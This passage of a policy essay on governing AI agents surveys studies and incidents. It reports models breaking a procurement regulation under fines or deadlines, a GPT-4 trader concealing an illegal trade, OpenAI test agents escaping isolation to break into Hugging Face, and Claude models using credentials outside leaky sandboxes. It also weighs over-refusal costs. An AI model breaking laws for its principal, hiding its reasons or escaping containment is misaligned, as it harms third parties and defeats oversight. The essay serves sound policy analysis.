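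In this version, with no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed the rule every time by choosing a certified supplier. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same as the extra cost of obeying. If the chance of a fine were 10%, breaking the rule would save $2,400 − $240 = $2,160 on average. With this information added, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%.

 

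An agent that treats a fine as a price behaves like Holmes's bad man. People sometimes do the same. Okamoto and colleagues cite a well-known study of daycare centers, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine. Other models ignored the fine, but an urgent deadline defeated nearly all of them. These are the percentages of purchases from certified suppliers for six of the models:

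| Model | Clear rule | Clear rule, small fine | Vaguer rule, small fine, urgent deadline | Same, plus an order to obey all laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 9 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 0 | 8 |

Compliance also fell when a manager gave blanket permission to choose any supplier, dropping to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine level. News that another company had paid a fine increased compliance, raising Grok's from 8% to 92% in one condition.

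The deadline results look worse than they are. The vaguer rule mentioned a state regulation on large purchases but was much less clear about what Penny had to do, and certified suppliers were too slow for an urgent order. The study's overall compliance range, from 43.5% to 89.5%, also needs careful interpretation. In a third of the conditions behind it, the researchers told Penny that certified suppliers weren't mandatory but still counted other choices as noncompliant. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, and none came from Anthropic, so the figures don't show how today's strongest agents would behave. The fall in Gemini's compliance is harder to dismiss because it happened under a clear rule.

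Penny rarely hid what it was doing. In 96% of 6,743 noncompliant choices, its explanation mentioned the regulation, so a reviewer who read it could have caught the problem. Asking Penny to double-check often produced a lawful choice. Okamoto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager and then concealed the reason.

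Penny knew about the regulation, but *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would avoid illegal actions when a harmless request gave no warning of a legal problem. The researchers wrote 60 requests in six areas, including data protection, copyright and discrimination, and used a model to expand them to 600. Each request could be carried out legally or illegally, and software compared the agent's tool calls with a list based on EU law. The seven models acted legally in 38.1% to 55.3% of the runs that counted.

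Adding the relevant legal text to the instructions barely changed the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model tested this way. That is discouraging for the idea that agents can be made lawful by giving them the text of the law. But the models are now more than a year old, and the expanded requests were of uneven quality. In the worst category, only about 30% of runs used the necessary tool, and the researchers discarded the rest.

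*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) notes that agent benchmarks generally measure only whether the agent finished its task. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark that checks each step, because a test of the result alone can miss an agent's failure to encrypt a file or ask for consent.

### An extra $50 for a phonograph

An agent can obey every law and still serve the wrong person. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who tells an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another seller offers an identical model for $300.

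One possible reason is a commission. Desai and Riedl cite a report that Daydream, an AI shopping service, receives 20% of sales. At that rate, the company behind the agent would earn $70 on the $350 phonograph. If the cheaper seller paid the same commission, the company would earn $60, so choosing the $350 phonograph would earn it $10 more and cost its user $50 more. If the cheaper seller paid no commission, the company would gain the whole $70.

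The agent might instead prefer the expensive seller because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the developer trained into the model. Nobody takes a secret profit, but the user still pays $50 for a choice somebody else made. Some users would gladly pay it, and the agent could find out by asking.

The usual training aims of being helpful, honest and harmless don't clearly rule out either purchase, because the agent helped and did no obvious harm. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to add loyalty as a fourth aim. They think a ban on conflicts of interest may be precise enough for companies to build agents that comply and to prove it. A tester could offer an agent identical products at different prices, add a commission to some of the trials and see whether the agent spends more in those trials.

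When two phonographs differ only in price, a loyal agent's choice is easy. If the cheaper one arrives a week later or has a shorter warranty, a loyal agent might reasonably choose either. Kolt warned in *Governing AI Agents* that translating the legal duty of loyalty into rules for AI agents is far from straightforward.

The other proposed aim is for AI agents to disclose whom they represent. Riedl and Desai note that this would let a restaurant refuse bots that resell tables but accept an agent booking for a regular customer. Training a model to be honest doesn't necessarily teach it to disclose this. Agency law doesn't require human agents to do so, but some scholars want the law to require it of AI agents.

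### Whose instructions come first

The order in which a model ranks its instructions, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, can divide its loyalty. As Desai and Riedl describe the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, a model should obey the platform first, then the developer who built the application, then the user. If the developer secretly tells a shopping agent to favor one seller and the user asks for the best price, the agent should follow the developer's instruction.

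OpenAI describes an assistant for a shop called Acme. The developer tells it to steer customers toward Acme's products, and a customer asks for a competitor's. OpenAI approves when the assistant declines and offers something similar from Acme. This is reasonable for a shop assistant, since customers know it works for the shop, but it would be disloyal in an agent that a company advertises as the customer's personal shopper.

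Always putting the user first would create other problems, because ranking the company higher lets it stop users from getting help with a bomb. Desai and Riedl want the order to depend on the subject. A company could forbid harmful acts but could not use its higher rank to profit secretly at the user's expense. This matters most when the agent's owner also sells goods. Amazon has said its shopping assistant, Rufus, was on course to add $10 billion in sales in a year, and Desai and Riedl think the company may have to show that Rufus doesn't favor Amazon's own products.

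OpenAI's newer rules deal with part of the problem. The *Model Spec* (October 2025) combines fixed rules with defaults, some of which developers and users can change. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that neither developers nor users can authorize breaking the law. It also says that the company intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

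That last promise doesn't cover a shopping agent that another company builds on OpenAI's model. The developer still ranks above the user there, so Desai and Riedl's example remains possible. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow its rules. It has published a test with 596 prompts, covering 225 specific points in those rules, that outsiders can use to check some of the gaps.

### Whether an agent should be a legal person

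Some scholars would give agents rights as well as duties. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that denying agents legal personality would gain nothing once they "wield significant amounts of executive power". Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib go further in *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025). According to Desai and Riedl, Goldstein and Salib expect AI with human-like general abilities to arrive soon and think the law should then treat it as it treats humans.

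Legal personhood for agents has practical advantages. Corporations can own property, sign contracts and appear in court because the law treats them as persons, even though they aren't human. An agent with the same status could hold money to compensate people it harmed, and a seller would know who had made a contract.

Desai and Riedl object that companies would use such agents to avoid liability. Air Canada tried this when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity. Suppose the law had made the furniture shop's agent a person, solely responsible for the $400,000 break-in at the freight company. If the agent's account held $10,000, the freight company would lose the other $390,000, and the shop and the developer would pay nothing. Corporate law already lets owners limit their losses this way, and Desai and Riedl don't want to extend the privilege to software.

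Lawmakers could remove the shield by making the company liable too, or by requiring the agent to carry enough insurance. But if the company pays anyway, personhood adds little for the victim. Supporters would then have to justify personhood by other benefits, such as clearer contracts, or by arguing that agents deserve rights.

Legal actors, as O'Keefe and his co-authors define them, avoid much of this dispute because developers and users stay responsible for making their agents obey. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that agents are becoming subjects of law in practice, whatever their formal status. If a startup's agent copies data from websites against their terms of service, its conduct could be a legal wrong if a human did the same. Kolt notes that recent California and New York laws on advanced models already use this comparison, referring to conduct that would be murder,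 assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

### Vague laws, imperfect training and unwilling customers

Lawyers used to doubt that machines could follow the law, because programmers would have to translate every vague phrase into code. Language models have largely removed that problem because they can read statutes and cases in ordinary language. An agent can also look up which country's rules apply and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear. Limiting an agent's duty to core laws helps too, because murder and fraud are illegal almost everywhere, while rules about toner suppliers vary by place.

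Law-following agents would still face hard cases, and one that refuses too readily could be useless. Suppose a department gives its agents 10,000 orders a day, ten of them illegal. If the agents refuse 95% of the illegal orders and mistakenly refuse 1% of the lawful ones, they will make about 9.5 correct refusals and 100 mistaken ones. A human lawyer could review 110 refusals a day, but somebody would need the authority to overrule the agents, and a corrupt official might seek that authority. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a law-following requirement would interfere with the US president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think it would not, but they want a stronger legal argument before Congress relies on one.

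O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that training offers no guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably obey rules, and the toner experiment shows how easily ordinary office pressure can outweigh legal pressure. They see this as a reason to demand proof before deployment, not to give up on lawful agents. A department could also combine training with a permission system. An agent with no tool for issuing arrest warrants can't issue an illegal one, even if its training fails. Training would then matter most for the powers the agent does need.

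Loyalty and law-following conflict whenever a user would benefit from breaking the law. Both proposals put the law first. Riedl and Desai want agents to be loyal except where that would violate the law, and human agents likewise have no duty to obey illegal instructions. But customers may not want to pay for lawful agents. A lawful Penny costs its employer $2,400 more for each order of toner, and O'Keefe and his co-authors call every such limit "a tax on the principal's goals". They expect henchmen to sell well unless the law discourages companies from making or using them.

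## The view that agents need public rules of their own

Before a shop can turn away a suspicious order from an agent, or a court can make a company pay for its agent's mistakes, somebody has to find out that an agent was involved and who was behind it. Some scholars therefore want public rules that would make agents easier to recognize, trace and stop. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, called for such rules in a July 2024 *Atlantic* article and explained them at greater length that October in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024).

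### Agents that nobody is watching

Zittrain describes agents by three properties that vary in degree. The first is how much an agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. The second is how freely it can act outside the chat window, for example by ordering a pizza or trading shares. The third is how long it keeps running without anyone's attention, which is the basis of his best argument for public rules.

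A subscription normally limits what an agent can do unattended, because somebody has to keep paying and can be traced through the payments. But a user can buy years of computing in advance and leave the agent running. In Zittrain's most disturbing example, which he calls a curse, someone with a grudge spends $500 on an agent to make another person miserable online. The agent follows the victim onto social networks and dating sites, posing as many different people, and continues long after its owner has forgotten the grudge. On any one site, the harassment may look like only a few rude accounts.

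Zittrain also worries about programs that behave sensibly on their own but badly together. His example is the Amazon price war over the book about flies. One seller always charged 1% less than the other. The other always charged about 30% more than the first, perhaps because it had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if a customer ordered. By these rough figures, each round of repricing multiplied the price by

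0.99 × 1.30 ≈ 1.29.

A $20 book would pass $24 million in about eight weeks at one round a day. Neither seller had a reason to watch for the combined effect. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* warns of similar cascades among millions of agents, each doing what its owner intended.

In 1988, Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the internet far more widely than he had intended. The network was small and experts ran most of its machines, so they could clean up the mess fairly easily. Today nobody keeps an inventory of where people have installed AI models or what they expected the models to do. Zittrain compares the models to asbestos, a useful material that people had to search for in walls after discovering a problem with it. He would label agents now to avoid a similar search later.

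One of Zittrain's proposals is to give an agent a limited number of steps, after which it would pause until a person restarted it. The proposal copies a rule for data on the internet, which travels in packets that one router passes to the next. Each packet carries a limit on the number of these hops, and a router discards any packet that has used them up, so that lost data doesn't circulate forever.

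He also wants agents to carry something like a license plate. A message from an agent would include a mark showing that an agent sent it, along with a way to reach the person or process responsible. The mark wouldn't have to reveal the owner's name, just as a cyclist can report a dangerous driver's plate to the police without learning who owns the car.

To encourage labeling, Zittrain suggests capping the liability of companies whose agents carry a label. A cap could weaken liability's incentive to take precautions. In the earlier example of a $10 million harm, any cap below $5 million would give even a rich company a reason to skip the precaution, and lawmakers would rarely know how high to set the cap.

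### Why the usual ways of managing an agent don't suit software

Kolt draws on economics to reach similar conclusions in *Governing AI Agents*. Economists have long studied the problems that arise when one person relies on another who knows more about the job and may want something different. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which website to use, whom to sell to or what sales tactics are acceptable, and may struggle to find out afterward what the agent did. The agent may also create other agents to help, and it is unclear whether these should report problems only to the agent that created them or also to the user.

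An employer who gave this job to a human manager could offer a share of the profits, check the accounts and fire the manager for misconduct. Kolt argues that none of these methods transfers easily to software. A share of the profits doesn't motivate a program that has no use for money. Developers could train an agent to value its own funds, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. A share of the profits also won't fix the many failures that come from an AI agent's incompetence rather than disloyalty.

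Monitoring is difficult because agents work quickly and in large numbers, and because people use them to avoid doing the work themselves. Other AI agents could check their work, but these can fail in the same ways and may make people less careful. A user can usually stop using a bad agent, but this may be expensive once a business depends on it.

These arguments are stronger for the agent than for the company that supplies it, because companies do respond to money. Kolt accepts this, and liability is one of his three principles. He would place it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm and pay for it. He also warns against copying agency law too closely. That law often ties a principal's liability to how much control it has over the agent, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

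Kolt's principle of *inclusivity* is that an agent shouldn't serve its user at everyone else's expense. For example, an agent running an online shop shouldn't make money by charging some customers unfairly high prices. Desai and Riedl object that a list of interests is little use without a way to rank them. One of Kolt's own examples shows why the objection is a good one. If one company's agents represent both the buyer and the seller, every dollar off the price helps one customer and costs the other. Inclusivity doesn't determine what price the agents should agree on, and Kolt leaves such questions open.

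Kolt's remaining principle, *visibility*, is easier to turn into rules. He draws on *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) for three measures: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents have done. He also wants outside auditors to have more access to the models that agents run on.

### The agent that kept booking tables

An invented case helps compare these measures with others researchers have proposed. Leo likes trying new restaurants, so he pays for two years of computing and tells an agent to book three tables every Friday. He plans to choose one and cancel the others. After 13 weeks he moves abroad and stops reading the agent's messages. The agent books three tables a week for the remaining 91 weeks, leaving 273 tables empty. Ordinary checks don't stop the agent, because Leo's account is genuine and the restaurants don't charge for bookings,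 and no single restaurant loses enough to investigate.

With an *identifier*, each restaurant would know that an agent made the booking and how to contact the agent's owner. It could ask Leo to confirm on Thursday and release the table if he didn't answer. This would work well, but only at restaurants that made the effort to ask.

*Registration* would connect the identifier to someone who is legally responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note that technical standards can already establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties every agent to at least one identified person or organization. Software would check the agent's legal terms each time it acted, and organizations would admit only registered agents. A restaurant could then find out whom to bill, but collecting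 $100 from someone who has moved abroad may not be worth the effort. According to Kolt, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* had already suggested identifiers comparable to business registrations in 2023, along with ledgers of agents' actions.

*Logs* would show all 273 bookings and Leo's failure to answer any messages. They would help a court decide whether Leo or the agent company should pay, but they wouldn't free a table unless someone read them in time. Monitoring software could read them and alert the agent company after a few weeks without a reply from Leo.

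*Incident reporting* would bring together complaints that look trivial separately. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes channels through which people and other agents could report problems. A restaurant with one empty table has little reason to suspect a runaway agent, but an office that received reports from 50 restaurants would see the same identifier repeatedly. The paper also proposes rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. A rollback could cancel the agent's bookings for next Friday, but it couldn't fill tables that had already sat empty.

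Someone would then need a *way to shut the agent off*. The company that hosts it could do this, and a public rule could require the company to act on complaints when the owner can't be found. If Leo's agent had passed the bookings to other agents, the company would have to stop those agents too.

Zittrain's step limit would work even if nobody complained. If the agent takes 50 steps a week and must pause after 500 steps without hearing from Leo, it stops within 10 weeks and leaves at most 30 tables empty. That makes the limit the best remedy here, because the problem began when Leo stopped paying attention. It would suit other agents less well. Pausing an agent that monitors the temperature of a vaccine freezer, for example, could do more harm than letting it run. Zittrain would allow different limits for different kinds of agent, but someone would have to set them. Owners may also renew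 an agent's permission to run without thinking, just as people grant an app whatever permissions it requests.

### What developers disclose

Kolt was also a senior author of *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much the public can find out about agents. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, websites and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results.

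They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries about safety (56%). Only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Most agents didn't disclose to users or third parties by default that they were AI. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

An earlier edition of the index covered 67 agents, including many that were less widely used. Fewer than 20% of their developers had disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% had reported outside safety evaluations, according to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025). The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure improved.

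These figures measure what companies publish. A company may test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private, and the researchers ran no tests of their own. The findings are still good evidence that outsiders can't check most developers' safety work. A restaurant deciding whether to accept an agent, or an insurer deciding what to charge to cover one, has little information about how safe it is.

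Staufer and colleagues also found that nearly all 30 agents depended on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A flaw in one of these could affect many products. But this dependence makes public rules more practical, because a government could reach most of the popular agents through a few companies.

### Official rules and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires some of what Kolt wants. It mandates human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring for certain AI systems, particularly those it classifies as high-risk. These duties depend on the kind of system and its use, so an agent that books restaurant tables could easily fall outside them. In the United States, the White House task force's October order deals with incident reporting.

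On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the company's public statements about safety were misleading. The suit suggests that a government may be able to act without new rules for agents, but California acted only after the alleged attacks.

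Technical standards have developed further. The Model Context Protocol, revised in July 2026, specifies how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol specifies how they communicate with each other. Microsoft sells a system for managing agents' identities. In September, the chipmaker NVIDIA launched a platform that confines each agent to an isolated part of a computer and can quarantine one that tries to leave.

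A company can therefore identify and stop its own agents if it chooses to. These tools would help Leo's restaurants only if his agent's provider used them and shared the agent's identity with outsiders. Blycha and colleagues argue that no existing system assigns legal responsibility across organizations at the speed agents work. However, they are promoting their own design, which they say still needs to be tested in practice.

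### Whether bad actors would ignore the rules

Desai and Riedl doubt that a labeling law would pass, and they expect bad actors to ignore any that did, as spammers have ignored other rules. Zittrain anticipated part of this objection. He argues that if most agents come from large companies and carry labels, an agent without one will attract suspicion. For example, a pizzeria that receives an order for a thousand pizzas from an unlabeled agent can ask who is placing it.

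His reply works only if the pizzeria can tell that an agent placed the order. Suppose it receives 800 orders from people and 200 from agents. All but 10 of the agents carry labels, and two of those 10 are malicious. If the pizzeria can recognize agents, it needs to question only 10 orders to find the two bad ones, which would otherwise be hidden among 810 unlabeled orders. A labeling rule would therefore need a reliable way to detect agents or a way for people to prove that they are human. Researchers have proposed credentials that would let people prove this without revealing their identity, but honest customers would have to go to the trouble of getting them.

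The objection is strong in the case of the owner of Zittrain's curse, who would leave off the label. It is much weaker in the case of Leo, who had no reason to hide his agent and would probably have accepted whatever label and step limit came with the product. Public rules could prevent many accidents even if criminals evaded every rule.

Desai and Riedl also argue that existing software already makes monitoring possible. They accuse Kolt of contradicting himself by recommending tools for monitoring agents while saying that monitoring won't work. But Kolt's claim is narrower. He agrees that agents can keep more detailed records than people do, but he worries that people can't review those records fast enough and that outsiders often can't see them at all. Even if Leo's agent had left a perfect record with every restaurant, nobody would have seen all 273 bookings together.

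Desai and Riedl are more convincing when they complain that Kolt's principles don't give engineers anything specific to build. That is true of inclusivity, but engineers can build identifiers, logs and a limit of 500 steps. Desai and Riedl also want agents to disclose whom they act for, but would rely on training and on pressure from businesses that deal with agents. Zittrain and Kolt could reply that by the end of 2025 this pressure hadn't led most developers to disclose even that their agents were AI.

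Mandatory labels could also strengthen companies that are already powerful. If every agent had to identify itself, Amazon could more easily turn away all its rivals' agents, not just Perplexity's, including those that would find its customers a better price. Zittrain has long defended an internet on which people can introduce something new without permission, and a register of agents allowed to do business would be a large exception. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by forbidding large platforms from refusing properly labeled agents without a good reason, though they would have to define what counts as one.

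## Whether agents, or people misusing them, can get around the controls

A shop can turn an AI agent away only if it can tell the agent from a customer and enforce the refusal. Desai and Riedl's case for relying on existing interfaces rests on the assumption that shops can do both. Since their first draft appeared in 2025, a court case over a shopping agent has tested that assumption, and agents that OpenAI was testing have broken into another company's systems.

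### Agents that look like customers

An agent that orders through a shop's API usually has to identify itself with a key that the shop issued. The shop knows who holds the key and can cancel it. A computer-use agent needs no key because it clicks through the shop's website as a customer would, often in a browser where the customer has already logged in. The shop's server may receive much the same requests as if the customer were clicking.

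The simplest ways for websites to recognize programs or keep them out rely on cooperation. With every request, a browser sends a user-agent string, a short label that gives its name and version. A company can put its agent's name in that label or leave it out. A site can also post a file called robots.txt that lists the programs it wants to keep away. Amazon added two of OpenAI's programs to its list, but the list isn't legally binding and bots can ignore it, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

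An agent with a command line, such as OpenClaw, can also get around limits that its own developer set. If the developer leaves out a tool for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with an operating system command. It can also write a short program to do a job it has no tool for. Leaving out tools therefore restrains this kind of agent very little, and a permission system would have to check its commands as well as its tool calls.

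Controls that apply to every customer still work on a disguised agent. Marla's credit limit, for example, is the same whether she or her agent places the order. But a shop may want stricter rules for agents, such as asking the customer to confirm any order over $200, and it can apply those only to agents it recognizes.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important court case on this question concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

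Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon said the shopping continued despite a cease-and-desist demand and attempts at technical blocks, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

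Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, and a similar California law. To win under the federal statute, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Comet's users had given the Assistant access to their accounts, but Amazon had not authorized that access.

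On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney decided that Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It would have barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and made it destroy the data it had obtained there. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, notes that the order never took effect because the courts put it on hold while Perplexity appealed.

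The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, threw out the injunction on August 4. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person and considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced". They read "access" to mean entering a computer, and Perplexity's servers had never communicated with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals just for using an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reason.

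Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges found this evidence weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon's security concerns did not convince them either. Bad purchases may be a problem for customers, but Amazon had not shown that they justified an emergency order.

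The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service and to bring other kinds of claims. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacted Amazon directly from its developer's servers, or that acted more independently of its user.

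Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). This is close to Desai and Riedl's argument, and Amazon wanted the hacking statute to back it. The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

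Amazon then changed its approach. On September 21, it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court by telling the judges something its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The judges based their decision on how Comet communicates, so a serious error about that could reopen the question. With the injunction gone, the case was back in the district court.

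Contract law can be effective. In an earlier dispute, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ didn't violate the hacking statute by copying public LinkedIn pages. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, as Ropes & Gray recounts. But Amazon's clearest agreement is with its customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now sue the people who use Comet. Doing so could cost Amazon sales, since those people also shop there.

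A shop can also block an agent. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, so Amazon must have recognized it some other way. This is good evidence that a shop can detect at least some unlabeled agents, although the messages don't show how many Amazon misses.

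Amazon's reasons for refusing an agent may have little to do with whether customers want the purchases. When it blocked Meta's Muse assistant, it cited concerns about security and privacy, but it also objected that Muse bypasses its personalized shopping pages. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a fight over who controls the relationship with customers. A shop may therefore block a rival's agent but still accept a mistaken $400 order from its own.

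### How far a shop could still refuse

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced on July 21, 2026, would limit this power. It would require the platforms it covers to let users appoint an agent that can shop, manage accounts and post for them "on the same terms as a user". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that supply agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and accept duties that users can't sign away, including following the user's instructions, avoiding self-dealing and keeping records that others can audit. In return, platforms would have to give registered agents access on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms".

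A covered platform could no longer refuse an agent just because it came from a rival, or give its own agent better access. It could still impose security and privacy requirements and cut off a malicious agent. It would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them. If the bill covered Amazon's store and Meta registered Muse, Amazon could refuse Muse for mishandling passwords but not for bypassing its personalized pages.

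The bill therefore preserves the refusals that matter most to Desai and Riedl's argument, at least as written. It could also make agents easier to control, because a platform would know which orders came from them. But the phrase "on the same terms as a user" could cause trouble for a shop that wants to require confirmation for agents' orders over $200 and not for human customers' orders. The agent company might argue that what the shop calls a security requirement is discrimination.

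The bill has a larger gap. It assumes agents will use a separate entrance and doesn't address agents, such as Comet, that control the user's own browser. A company could avoid registration, and the duties and audits that come with it, by continuing to work through the browser. Reliable access might persuade many companies to register, but a company that wants to earn money from its users' data would have a reason not to, because the bill forbids registered agents from using that data for advertising. Congress could close the gap by letting platforms that offer agents a proper entrance block browser agents. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it.

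### Boundaries that failed

The agent in Amazon v. Perplexity entered with a customer's permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment cut off from the open internet and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, but OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of July 18, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, according to a Reuters report cited by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

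Hugging Face had never agreed to let these agents in. It had the right to refuse them, but its systems didn't keep them out. This is a counterexample to Desai and Riedl's inference that rogue acts are unlikely because an interface's owner decides who may use it. The inference holds only if the owner's security is good enough to stop the agent it faces.

The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, such as classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous activity) and automatic review. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) summarizes an incident report which found that production safeguards can reduce the measured tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold. Someone who trusts existing controls can fairly conclude that an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to break into systems. OpenAI also found no malicious intent and said the models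 were trying to solve their test.

Lee and Lee draw a different conclusion. They say that such safeguards lower the rate of attempts, but that only enforceable boundaries confined the agents. Both conclusions can be right. Suppose agents without safeguards would attempt a break-in on one difficult task in 1,000. A hundredfold reduction to one in 100,000 would be a large improvement, but a company whose agents perform 10 million such tasks would still see about 100 attempts.

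Hugging Face emphasized persistence, counting 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. It said that agents greatly increase the number of routes an attacker can try. A barrier that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts would still fail about 18 times in 17,600. That figure is only a rough guide, because not every action was an attempt to get past a barrier. Still, a control that would stop a person, who gives up after a few dozen failures, may not stop an agent that keeps trying.

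The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that same month, and a more capable prototype that it has since deactivated. The incident may therefore not have required a secret model, but the published accounts don't show how far GPT-5.6 Sol would have got alone.

Anthropic's incident with the visa applications was much milder. The State Department's website accepted the applications, but the department processed none of them. A later check can therefore catch what an earlier one lets through, if the harm happens at the later stage.

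Newer models may also be less likely to cross boundaries. Anthropic ran recent Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed environment) and recorded how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

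That is a reduction of more than 90% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, and it suggests that training can do a great deal. It doesn't make a weak sandbox safe. If a model uses 3.1% of such openings, and each case is independent, the chance that it uses at least one of 22 openings is

1 − (1 − 0.031)^22 ≈ 0.50.

Mythos 5's chance would exceed 50% after only two. Anthropic built these environments to be leaky, so the figures don't show how often models escape in ordinary use. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

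### Criminals, open models and resold access

Desai and Riedl also expect traceable accounts and models' refusals to deter people who want to do harm. Both depend on those people using a company's model through their own accounts.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own or rented computers, so its developer can't stop an attacker by closing an account. When access is resold, the AI company can investigate the account, but it may lead to the reseller instead of the attacker.

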